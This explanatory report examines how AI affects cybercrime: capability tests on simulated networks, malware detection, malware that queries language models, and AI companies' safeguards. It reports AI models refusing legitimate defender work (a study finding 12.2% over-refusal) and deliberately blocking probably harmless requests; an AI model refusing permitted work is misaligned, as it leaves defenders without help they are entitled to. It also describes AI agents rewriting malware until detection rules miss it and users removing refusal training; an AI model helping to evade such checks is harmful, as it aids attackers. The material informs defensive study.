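Both things changed together, so the results cannot show which mattered more. AISI's own measurements suggest that newer models would have helped a good deal on their own. AISI estimates the length of the security tasks a model can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI calculated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, for tasks the models completed 80% of the time. At that rate, it would have more than tripled between August 2025, the date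 of the chatbots in the trial, and April 2026. AISI had previously estimated a doubling every eight months, and newer models were already ahead of the revised estimate.

Most of the banned hacking accounts that Anthropic studied had misused Claude Code, a coding agent, so the follow-up with agents is closer than the trial to how malicious users already worked.

The follow-up has weaknesses that are not apparent from its title. RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves and no novices took part, so it was not a second trial. A security researcher who types a naive request can still recognize a stuck process or a finished challenge, but a real beginner might not. The researchers also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target system, so at least one run was easier than it would have been on a fresh system.

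Even so, it is hard to dispute that AI lowered the skill needed, because the agent required so little from the person that a beginner's lack of knowledge would often not have mattered.

### A hardened network and no human help

AISI published a harder test on 1 December 2026. Its researchers built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that building it took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC reviewed its design. It had separate Active Directory systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the business. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no deliberately planted weakness for the models to find.

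The models started with no valid login, on a computer that could reach the network, and had to gain administrator control of the Windows machines in the research section. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

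Without being told how to proceed, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that as recently as April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network.

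The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, and AISI was open about them. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect what the models do in public use. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest account of the others:

- Automatic security software was running, but there was no security team to notice the attack and respond.
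- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal machines directly. They should have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines first.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it did not work properly on the simulated computers.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The router mistake is the most problematic of these because it removed a stage of the attack, so AISI's results do not show that the models could have got through the outer machines. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model might each have improved the results.

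AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker (uplift), but its test is evidence about what a human would still have to do. In the part of an attack that AISI simulated, the human supplied only an objective and the money to pursue it.

Most people cannot get these models without safeguards. AISI compared the leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open-weight models were about seven months behind on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April. If the same gap held for Zero Energy, a downloadable model could solve it by the middle of 2027, although progress on one test is an uncertain guide to progress on another.

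### What the hacking tests leave out

RAND's challenges and Zero Energy tested breaking into systems, not writing the kind of malware the July headlines brought to mind. An attacker may write malicious code during a break-in, and the agents did write their own tools. But an infostealer has to work on thousands of strangers' computers, and ransomware has to lock files in a way that the attacker can reverse after payment. A model could be very good at getting into one network and still produce unreliable ransomware. The tests are only indirect evidence for the claim about malware, in that both tasks require writing code, running it and correcting the errors.

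The targets also had no active defense. Sperisen and colleagues expect AI agents to solve nearly all challenges of this type soon, and argue that useful tests will need human defenders who can spot and counter attacks. They add that such tests are much more expensive and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Tests of attack alone also don't measure any help AI gives defenders.

In another respect, the tests may be harder than real attacks. Security analyst Adrian Sanabria points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges. Criminals want easy money, so they take the simplest route. The attacker in the June intrusion got in with a stolen password and needed no clever technique. RAND's participants could fail a difficult challenge and still be able to commit a crime like that one, with or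 without AI.

### From a request to a profit

A novice who wants to make money from malware has to get code that runs, make it do what they intended, get it into a victim's network, and turn the attack into income. The evidence that AI helps is strong for the first step and gets weaker with each later one.

Getting code that runs has become much easier. Security people call unskilled attackers who depend on other people's programs "script kiddies". Sperisen and colleagues observe that these attackers once needed a better programmer to prepare the code before they could use even a publicly known flaw, whereas Claude Code can write and run such a script on request. Some of the AI-written scripts that Huntress found in 2025 failed to run, but an agent can detect such a failure and try again. The main remaining obstacles are refusals by the model and, for some people, installing the agent, which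 a chatbot can help with.

Code can run without an error message and still do the wrong thing, like the supposed Coinbase stealer from 2025, which collected nothing. Agents do best where they can check their own work, as they can in a capture-the-flag challenge by seeing whether they found the hidden text. Someone writing malware gets much less feedback. A novice may not know what to test, and cannot see the victims' computers in advance. AI has probably lowered the skill needed for jobs with an obvious right answer, such as listing a network's accounts. For larger programs the evidence is mixed, and RAND's success rate would be a poor guide.

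Breaking into a badly maintained network now takes less skill. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can attack many systems with missing security updates "very soon, if not now". There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in the summer of 2026, while companies were testing their hacking abilities, some OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models got into real systems. These were capable models used by professionals, but in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing login details left exposed.

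The NCSC made two statements in autumn 2026 that bear on how far real attackers had adopted AI. On 3 November, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attackers using them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because attackers can switch to AI without carrying out more attacks in total.

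The details of the later statement are evidence against a dramatic fall in the skill required. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks using agent software designed for security testing. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The agency stressed speed, scale, persistence and lower cost. However, a typical attacker is not a novice, so the same software may still have given beginners abilities they had lacked.

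There is very little evidence on whether AI lowers the skill needed to profit from malware. RAND's and AISI's tests stopped once the attacker had control of a system. To make money, a criminal still has to find data worth stealing, frighten the victim into paying or find a buyer, and collect the money without getting caught. AI can help with parts of this, as when Claude worked out ransom demands for an extortionist in 2025. But Hughes and colleagues found that the criminal economy depends mainly on administration and dealing with customers, and being able to write code doesn't bring a novice customers. Many of the AI-written files that security firms have collected never reached a victim.

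### Fewer people, or less skilled people?

Anthropic made the strongest version of the claim that AI lowers the skill attackers need in September 2026. Under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", it argued that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals. It based this on cases in which a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

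Some of the work was on a scale that one person would have struggled to manage. One French-speaking criminal used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that the developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. That attacker also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens (digital passes that keep a user signed in) in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

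These examples are better evidence that AI reduces the number of people an attack needs than that it reduces the skill needed, because the attackers appear to have been experienced already. Anthropic suspects that the criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts. One of the attackers claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that he had also robbed. The spy's methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage. An experienced attacker who can do the work of ten people is still a serious problem.

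Anthropic's measure of uplift does not separate working faster from needing less skill. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. A spy who works twice as fast with AI has therefore received uplift, even if the work still required the spy's skill. Anthropic also had no control group, so its figure for what the attackers would have needed a year earlier is an informed estimate.

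Other evidence from 2026 suggests that skill still mattered a great deal. Cisco Talos reached that conclusion from attackers' logs. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, found the same pattern in a three-day competition with 36 challenges, which Mitchell (2026) describes in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*. Overall, the 120 teams that used AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the 958 that did not. Among elite teams the figure was as high as 4.1, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in other ways.

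The competition results, published in March, seem to contradict RAND's conclusion about April's agents. The difficulty of the tasks may explain much of the difference. The user's skill hardly matters when an agent can finish a job alone, as Claude Code did with RAND's challenges. But if the agent gets stuck or makes a mistake, the user has to notice and redirect it, which experts do far better.

Anthropic's heading is therefore accurate for a growing list of tasks, but not for attacks in 2026 in general. The list already includes account inventories like the one in the June intrusion and attacks on known flaws in unpatched systems. Zero Energy suggests that the list will grow to include much harder work, at least against unmonitored networks. The published evidence still suggests that people who were already skilled before using a chatbot have the advantage in writing malware that works reliably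 on other people's machines and in making a living from it.

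## Do existing defences still catch AI-written malware?

AI-written malware has to run on a computer that probably has security software, whether a beginner or an expert asked for it. Software that only checks files against a list of known malware will miss a program that an AI wrote for one attack. Software that monitors what programs do has a better chance of catching it, because a new program usually performs familiar actions. Most of the evidence for this comes from firms that sell such monitoring. A Russian espionage group has also used AI to respond quickly when security products caught its tools.

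### Why a new script gets past a list

Before a computer can block a file by its hash, several things have to happen in order:

1. Somebody comes across the file and passes it to a security firm.
2. The firm works out that the file is malicious.
3. The firm adds the file's hash to its list and sends the list to customers.
4. A customer's computer calculates the hash of a newly arrived file and finds it on the list.

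When the June attacker ran the directory-listing script, no security firm had added its hash to a list of known malware. Even if every firm had done so the next day, a copy that printed its messages in blue instead of cyan would have had a different hash.

A signature that matches a fragment of the file is harder to evade. A rule that matches the script's boastful title would also catch the blue copy. But it would probably miss a new script that an AI wrote from a similar request, because that script could have mostly different wording.

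This weakness is not specific to AI. *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit* (Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues, 2025) found that antivirus products can miss obvious signs of malware because their signatures are so strict that minor deviations defeat them.

### Why its actions are still visible

Any version of the June script has to ask a domain controller for the network's accounts, whatever its code looks like.

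Suppose a company has 800 employees. An office computer might look up a few dozen of their accounts in a day. The script requests all 800 at once, along with every computer and group. Rewriting the script changes its text and its hash, but a version that requested only a few dozen accounts would not list the whole directory. Monitoring software can look for the unusual volume of requests without any information about the file that sent them. The script also left traces on the server where it ran, because it created a folder of spreadsheets and compressed it. Huntress also concluded that AI can change the code but "cannot easily change the underlying mechanics" of listing a directory.

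Security software can detect an action without stopping it, though. A hash match can block a file before it runs, but behavioural detection often has to wait until the program does something suspicious. In June the script ran, and the attacker was still active on the server half an hour later. Huntress published a screenshot of its product identifying the activity but did not say when the alert appeared or how soon anyone acted on it.

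False alarms are another difficulty. An administrator taking an inventory of the office computers makes much the same bulk request as the intruder, so the software needs other clues, such as which account made the request and whether that account normally makes such requests. If it raises an alarm at every inventory, the staff will learn to ignore it.

### What Huntress, Unit 42 and Arctic Wolf agree on

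All three firms concluded that behavioural detection still works against AI-written malware. Unit 42 wrote that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", and that none of its samples had needed a new detection method. In Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests, many of the files were also detectable because they tried to tamper with the memory of other programs.

Several methods worked together to catch the fake recipe app in Unit 42's collection. The app carried a company's valid digital signature, so it at first looked legitimate in file checks. Unit 42's endpoint software then found that the customer's organisation had almost no other programs from that signer, and that the app's contents looked compressed or encrypted. The software blocked the app after a test run in the cloud produced the final verdict.

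Unit 42 credits the middle step to "behavioral analytics", although both clues describe the file rather than anything it did. Security firms use the term loosely, so a report that behavioural detection caught a program may mean that the program did something suspicious or only that the file looked odd.

Huntress would abandon signatures, while Arctic Wolf would keep them as a first layer. Arctic Wolf also recommends machine learning models that classify unfamiliar files by their structure and other features. Such a model can block a new program before it runs, which a hash list cannot do and behavioural monitoring often cannot. But the model only estimates whether a file is harmful, so it can block harmless files and let harmful ones through.

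### Seven versions of one script

Researchers at University College Cork, who were not selling a security product, tested the same idea in the peer-reviewed paper *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, June 2026). They had an AI coding tool write a short, simple data-stealing script for Linux, the operating system on many routers, cameras and smart home devices. The script compressed the contents of a folder and sent them to a server. To keep it harmless, the researchers used a made-up folder and had the script send the data back to the same computer.

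The researchers then had the AI write YARA rules that recognised the script, and rewrite the script to do the same job without matching them. The AI repeated this cycle, updating the rules to catch each new version before writing the next, until there were seven versions. All six rewrites got past the rules in place at the time. The researchers directed the work in ordinary language and did not edit the code by hand.

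In the second half of the experiment, all seven versions ran under two monitoring programs, strace, which records a program's requests to the operating system, and Falco, which issues a warning when an event matches a rule. Although the code differed a great deal between versions, every version was recorded reading the folder, compressing it and opening a network connection. Falco needed only two rules to flag all seven, one for reading the folder and one for the connection.

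The result supports Huntress's argument, but the test was uneven. The AI had instructions to get past the YARA rules and could test each new script against them, but it had no instructions to get past Falco. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour stays the same when an attacker changes only the code, but not what happens when the attacker also tries to disguise the behaviour. Roedig and colleagues plan to study that next.

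Both sets of rules were also unrealistically narrow. The AI wrote the YARA rules for these particular scripts, and the researchers acknowledge that a human analyst would probably have written broader ones. The Falco rules named the folder and the network address that the script used, which a defender in a real attack would not know in advance. The researchers did not test a commercial antivirus product.

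Falco also checks each event separately. It could warn that something had read the folder or opened a connection, but the researchers had to link the two warnings themselves. This was easy because the warnings appeared at almost the same time. A backup program could trigger the same warnings, since it also reads sensitive folders and sends data elsewhere. Roedig and colleagues reported no test on harmless programs, so the experiment does not show how many false alarms such rules would cause.

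Earlier experiments had mixed results. In 2023, Pa Pa and colleagues used ChatGPT to produce malicious tools and tested them against security products. Detection rates varied, and one endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which monitors activity on a computer, missed every tool, so monitoring behaviour does not guarantee detection. In 2025, Acosta-Bermejo and colleagues produced two sets of malware using different methods. The antivirus products on VirusTotal consistently detected one set but did not detect the other.

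The Cork findings are most worrying for cheap connected devices. A company laptop can run monitoring software all day, but a home router or camera may have too little computing power. Roedig and colleagues write that such devices rely on static detection, which examines a file without running it. The AI's rewrites defeated this method, and the researchers call for lighter behavioural monitoring that small devices could run.

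### A group that rebuilt its tools when products caught them

The best evidence that existing defences may fall short comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 described a Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries, embassies and makers of drone components. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a team of Russian state hackers.

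When a security product detected one of the group's tools, the group's AI agents rebuilt the tool until the product no longer detected it. Humans stepped in mainly to adjust the process.

A new detection signature used to be able to put such a group's custom tool out of use for weeks, because skilled people needed time to develop a replacement. Suppose, hypothetically, that defenders need 10 days to discover and block a new tool, and the group needs 14 days to replace it. The group then has a working tool for 10 days out of every 24, or 42% of the time. If AI agents can replace the tool in an hour, the group has one almost all the time, even though defenders still block each tool in 10 days.

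Defenders still have to find each new version, write a signature for it and distribute it. Anthropic therefore argues that AI has shifted the burden back to them. It adds that capable attackers can now get past traditional detections faster than defenders produce them, "at least in theory".

That qualification matters because Anthropic published no figures on how many times the agents rebuilt a tool, how long the rebuilt tools went unnoticed, or how many victims' security software missed them. Anthropic also introduces the case by referring to "static detections alone", which doesn't contradict the advice to monitor behaviour. But it did not say what kind of detection had originally caught the tools. Some of the products may have used behavioural methods, in which case the agents got past those too. A group that can test its tools repeatedly against a security product can keep changing them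 until the product misses them, whatever kind of clue it relies on.

The group stole much of its data by taking over cloud email accounts, not by running malware on victims' computers. It exported whole mailboxes, including those of at least two makers of drone components. Antivirus software on an employee's laptop would have had little to examine in such a theft. The email provider's records could still show an unfamiliar device downloading years of messages, however often the group rebuilt its malware.

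GTG-20006 was a well-resourced spy group that chose its targets. The June intruder ran a noisy script and then a file-sharing search tool that security products already recognised. Behavioural detection that would catch the intruder might not catch GTG-20006, so anyone who says it "still works" should specify which attackers it works against.

### Is malware that calls an AI harder to catch?

AI-calling malware sends requests to an LLM while it runs, so in principle it could do on the victim's computer what GTG-20006's agents did for its tools. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to do this. It could prompt Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's code, probably to escape signature detection, and one version was supposed to do so every hour. Each rewrite would have had a new hash, so a list of known files would always have been out of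 date.

PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, however. Its author had disabled the function that replaced the old code with the new, and Google found that the program could not compromise a device in that state. Even a finished version would have had to perform some recognisable actions. It was designed to start automatically with Windows and copy itself to USB drives and shared folders, and security software can look for these actions regardless of what the code contains.

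Google also described PROMPTSTEAL, which hackers working for the Russian government had used against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen querying an LLM in a live operation. It was disguised as an image generator and, in the background, queried an openly available Qwen model for the commands it needed to collect documents and information about the computer. The commands were not in the file, so searching it would not have revealed them. But once the program received them, it still had to run them, gather the documents in one place and send them out, which are much the same steps as in the Cork script.

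Other programs call an AI to no purpose. Unit 42's *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware*, published in March 2026, describes three nearly identical copies of an infostealer that contacted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in four different ways. In two of these, the program asked for the name of a technique for hiding itself or its messages, logged the answer and did nothing else with it. In the third, the model chose how many seconds the program should pause. The fourth added a polite message to the stolen data, next to a label that described it as LLM-enhanced.

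The log entry for the AI integration read "100% OPERATIONAL". Unit 42 called the integration "AI theater" and judged that its calls only added noise that defenders were likely to notice.

A second program in the same study made better use of a model. Before installing its main payload, it sent GPT-4 a description of the computer to check whether it was safe to continue. Malware has long made such checks with fixed lists, which analysts can read to learn what the author wanted to avoid. If a model decides, there may be no list to read. The method also has problems. In the log that Unit 42 published, GPT-4 once advised against continuing because the program had sent it almost no information.

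CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco Talos described in September 2026, treats the answers of up to four AI services as votes on each step of an attack. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's answer breaks ties. The models can choose only from a short menu, which includes stealing data and keeping the program running after a restart. Another option, moving to other computers, had no working code in the copy Talos examined. That copy also contained dummy access keys, so Fetterman and his colleagues worked out the design from the code and never saw the whole system run.

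CLOSEDQUORUM's design would defeat one common defence. Attackers usually control infected computers from their own servers, and defenders share lists of these servers so that networks can block them. CLOSEDQUORUM instead gets its instructions from commercial AI services, which thousands of legitimate programs also use. A company that blocked all of these services could cut off its own staff who rely on them.

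In other ways, a program like this is easier to catch than ordinary malware. A translation tool might contact one AI service, but very few legitimate programs contact several and also read the part of Windows that holds login details. Fetterman recommends looking for such combinations. The program also stops being useful if the models refuse, reply in the wrong format or limit the number of requests. If every model fails, it waits and tries again.

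Malware that calls an AI model also tends to contain traces that other malware lacks. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) lists the addresses of AI services, access keys and the written instructions for the model. A file with a new hash can still contain the address of a well-known AI company. The CAIRN tool searches for these traces in the file descriptions that malware collections already hold, so an analyst doesn't need to download or run the malware.

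Companies can also watch for the network connections. Elastic offers a ready-made rule, *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints*, that flags programs contacting popular AI services. Elastic advises investigators to check what started the program, whether it has set itself to run again, and what else it has done on the computer.

Such a rule will become less useful as more ordinary software uses AI. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, warns that attackers can hide malicious traffic among a company's normal AI requests, and reports finding malware that did so. Defenders also face false alarms, like those that developers' legitimate AI tools set off among Sophos's customers.

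On balance, the published examples are harder to stop with lists of bad files and servers, but not clearly harder to detect by their behaviour. This judgement rests on few cases, and several of the programs were unfinished. On 29 October, *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reported that Cisco Talos had observed another AI-integrated system for controlling infected computers, this one in the wild, whereas CLOSEDQUORUM was a design that may never have left its developer's hands.

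### Measures that would have hindered the June intruder

Several ordinary precautions could have made the June intrusion harder, and none depends on who or what wrote the script.

The first opportunity was the login. The attacker apparently came through the VPN, which keeps strangers away from the server's login screen but does little against someone with a stolen password. Restricting which accounts may use Remote Desktop to reach servers would have added a barrier, especially if the stolen account belonged to an employee who had no reason to log in to a server. Huntress did not say whose account it was.

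If the organisation had required a second login factor, the stolen password would not have been enough. Huntress did not say whether it did. Attackers can sometimes get around this protection. The criminals Google caught in May had an exploit that bypassed the second factor in one program, and other attackers steal the tokens that keep users logged in. Both methods take more effort than typing in a password.

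Script logging was evidently already on, since Huntress rebuilt the script from the log. Logging matters more when attackers write their own tools, because the log may hold the only copy defenders ever see. The records should go to a separate system, where an intruder who controls the server cannot easily delete them. Logging alone does not stop an attack, so somebody has to receive an alert and respond.

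An alert about the script's bulk directory queries could have given defenders about half an hour to disable the account before the file-copying program arrived. If they had done so, the attacker might have left with little more than a list of names. To limit false alarms, the organisation could exempt the few accounts that administrators use for inventories and watch those accounts closely instead.

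The last chance to catch the attack was during the file transfer. The copying program, s5cmd, is legitimate, so an antivirus product had no obvious reason to block it. But s5cmd sends files to Amazon's online storage, and an organisation that doesn't use that service could block its servers from connecting to it. One that does could set an alert for unusually large uploads, or for uploads to storage accounts it doesn't own.

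## What can AI companies and the law do about it?

Huntress did not say which model wrote the June script, so it is unclear whether any AI company had a chance to stop it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it before release, block harmful requests, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Most of these measures don't work once a criminal has downloaded a model, but criminal law can still apply, because many countries ban making malware for an attack, whatever tool the maker uses.

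### From training to account bans

Before releasing a model, Anthropic works with government bodies and private companies to test how much the model could help someone do harm in fields such as hacking, and whether its safeguards would work. AI companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals alone offer weak protection, as Cisco Talos found in attackers' logs, so the companies add other safeguards.

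One of these is a classifier, a separate AI system that runs alongside the main model and blocks dangerous uses. Anthropic uses classifiers on Claude Fable, the public version of its powerful Mythos model. SC Media reports that Fable's safeguards first check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, then use a classifier. The safeguards block hacking-related tasks or pass them to a less powerful Claude model.

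AI companies can monitor a user's requests together instead of judging each one alone. A request for a list of a network's accounts may be routine office work, but it looks more suspicious if the same person later asks how to pressure a victim into paying. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists a similar combination of measures for Gemini: classifiers, protections within the model, and disabling malicious accounts.

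Companies also learn from the accounts they ban. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used its study of banned accounts to improve its classifiers, and that it is developing ways to detect agents that carry out several stages of an attack on their own. Anthropic regularly shares technical details and findings with governments and other companies, which may then recognise the same attacker elsewhere.

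A banned user can still try again with another account or another company.

### The same request from an administrator and an intruder

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a script that lists every user and computer on their network. An administrator starting a new job might ask for this to find out what she has to look after, and an intruder with a stolen password might type the same words. Asking for a reason would not reliably distinguish them, because the intruder could claim to be the administrator.

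This is the dual-use problem: the same help can serve a defender or an attacker. Anthropic sorts security requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing or debugging malware, denial-of-service attacks | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into a network for an authorised test | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
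| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Network administration, fixing known flaws, studying how malware works | Allow |

The inventory request looks most like network administration, so these classifiers would probably have let it through if the June attacker had said nothing about a break-in. Blocking it would have inconvenienced many administrators and achieved little, given the free alternatives.

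*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to decide which requests to refuse without guessing at users' motives. The framework weighs how much an answer would contribute to an attack, and how dangerous that attack would be, against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users need such help. It also considers how technically complex the request is. By these criteria, it is easy to allow an account inventory and refuse working ransomware. An exploit for a newly discovered flaw is much harder to judge, because a tester may need it to prove that a client is at risk.

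### Fuller access for verified defenders

AI companies can also check who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* each describe a current programme that gives approved security workers fuller access to the company's models.

| Programme | Defensive work, such as analysing malware | Authorised attack testing |
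|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Red Team Access, for up to 75 people in an organisation; Specialized Access, for up to 25 who test systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Red, for organisations |
| Google's Fairwind | Approved organisations | The same organisations, which may simulate attacks with permission |

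Approved users still face limits. At every level, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. When OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026, it prohibited approved users from creating or deploying malware. Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so many defenders get fuller help only from weaker models.

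In July 2026, Anthropic's programme had one level of access, and the company's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* warned that Anthropic would sometimes turn down eligible applicants by mistake. The company introduced the three levels in October.

A verified account would be valuable to thieves, who have already stolen ordinary API keys to use AI at their victims' expense. Anthropic therefore requires organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication and replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys for Defense Access. It also normally keeps records of what approved users do, to look for misuse. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and use a physical security key.

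These checks favour organisations that can easily prove who they are, and a competent defender can fail them without having done anything wrong. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Google began with governments, operators of essential services and major technology platforms, and had more than 650 partners when the programme launched in September. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company might reject an organisation because of the laws where it operates, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

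### Blocking defenders or helping attackers

A company can make a filter stricter or looser, but the filter will still make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers send 100 of every 10,000 security requests. A strict filter blocks 90 of these and 1,200 of the 9,900 legitimate requests. A looser filter blocks 70 of the attackers' requests and 300 of the legitimate ones. The strict filter stops 20 more requests from attackers, but it also turns away 900 more from honest users.

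Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 20 attackers would have received, since 20 working exploits could matter far more than 20 account inventories. Anthropic argues for stricter filters on more capable models, and it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic also compares Fable 5 with what attackers can already use. It wants the model to help defenders find software flaws that other widely available models can find, but not the highly complex ones that usually only top experts could discover. It also blocks automatic exploit generation.

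Many security specialists thought Anthropic had gone too far. In *An open letter*, published in June 2026, they argued that programmers and security teams need AI to fix flaws before adversaries find them. They also said that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at hacking and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. If they are right, strict filters on one company's product slow defenders who follow the rules and send determined attackers to other models.

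Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often AI models refuse legitimate requests from defenders. They analysed 2,390 such requests from a competition in which American students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate ranged from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

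The models refused some of the most useful tasks most often. They refused 43.8% of requests for help in making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading activity logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words common in hacking, compared with 11.2% of others.

Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat these statements as suspicious because attackers make them too. This is a reason to check users' identity outside the conversation, as the verified-access programmes do.

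The three models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current products. The study also contained no requests from attackers, so it can't show how much harm the refusals might have prevented.

In a July 2026 incident involving newer models, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

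Verified access is meant for such emergencies, but it helps most if an organisation already has it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is a long wait during a break-in. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

### Models that anyone can download

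A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy. The developer cannot see what users request, close an account or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Publishing a model that is good at hacking therefore creates a permanent risk of misuse.

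These models are also catching up. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. They can be much cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

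The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the same month. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, examined it with UK AISI before its weights became public. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never produced an exploit that could take full control, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

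Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them after release, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the United States should restrict Chinese models, though it acknowledges their low cost and sophisticated coding. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposes allowing any model onto the market, open or closed, if it passes tests for dangers including cyberattacks.

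Either policy would affect law-abiding companies more than criminals. A bank might stop using a model that American regulators had rejected, but a thief in another country who already had a copy would keep using it. Tests would do more good if they led developers not to publish dangerous models, but American regulators have limited influence over developers in China.

If open models are several months behind, restricting a new closed model gives defenders those months to find and repair flaws, though the delay is only useful if they do the repairs. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in concluding that, because of progress in open models, it no longer matters who has access to the strongest closed ones.

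Defenders have good reasons to want open models. With one, Hugging Face could analyse the attack without sending the stolen credentials in its records to another company. UK AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights, and that users can rely on an open model because its maker cannot suddenly change or withdraw it.

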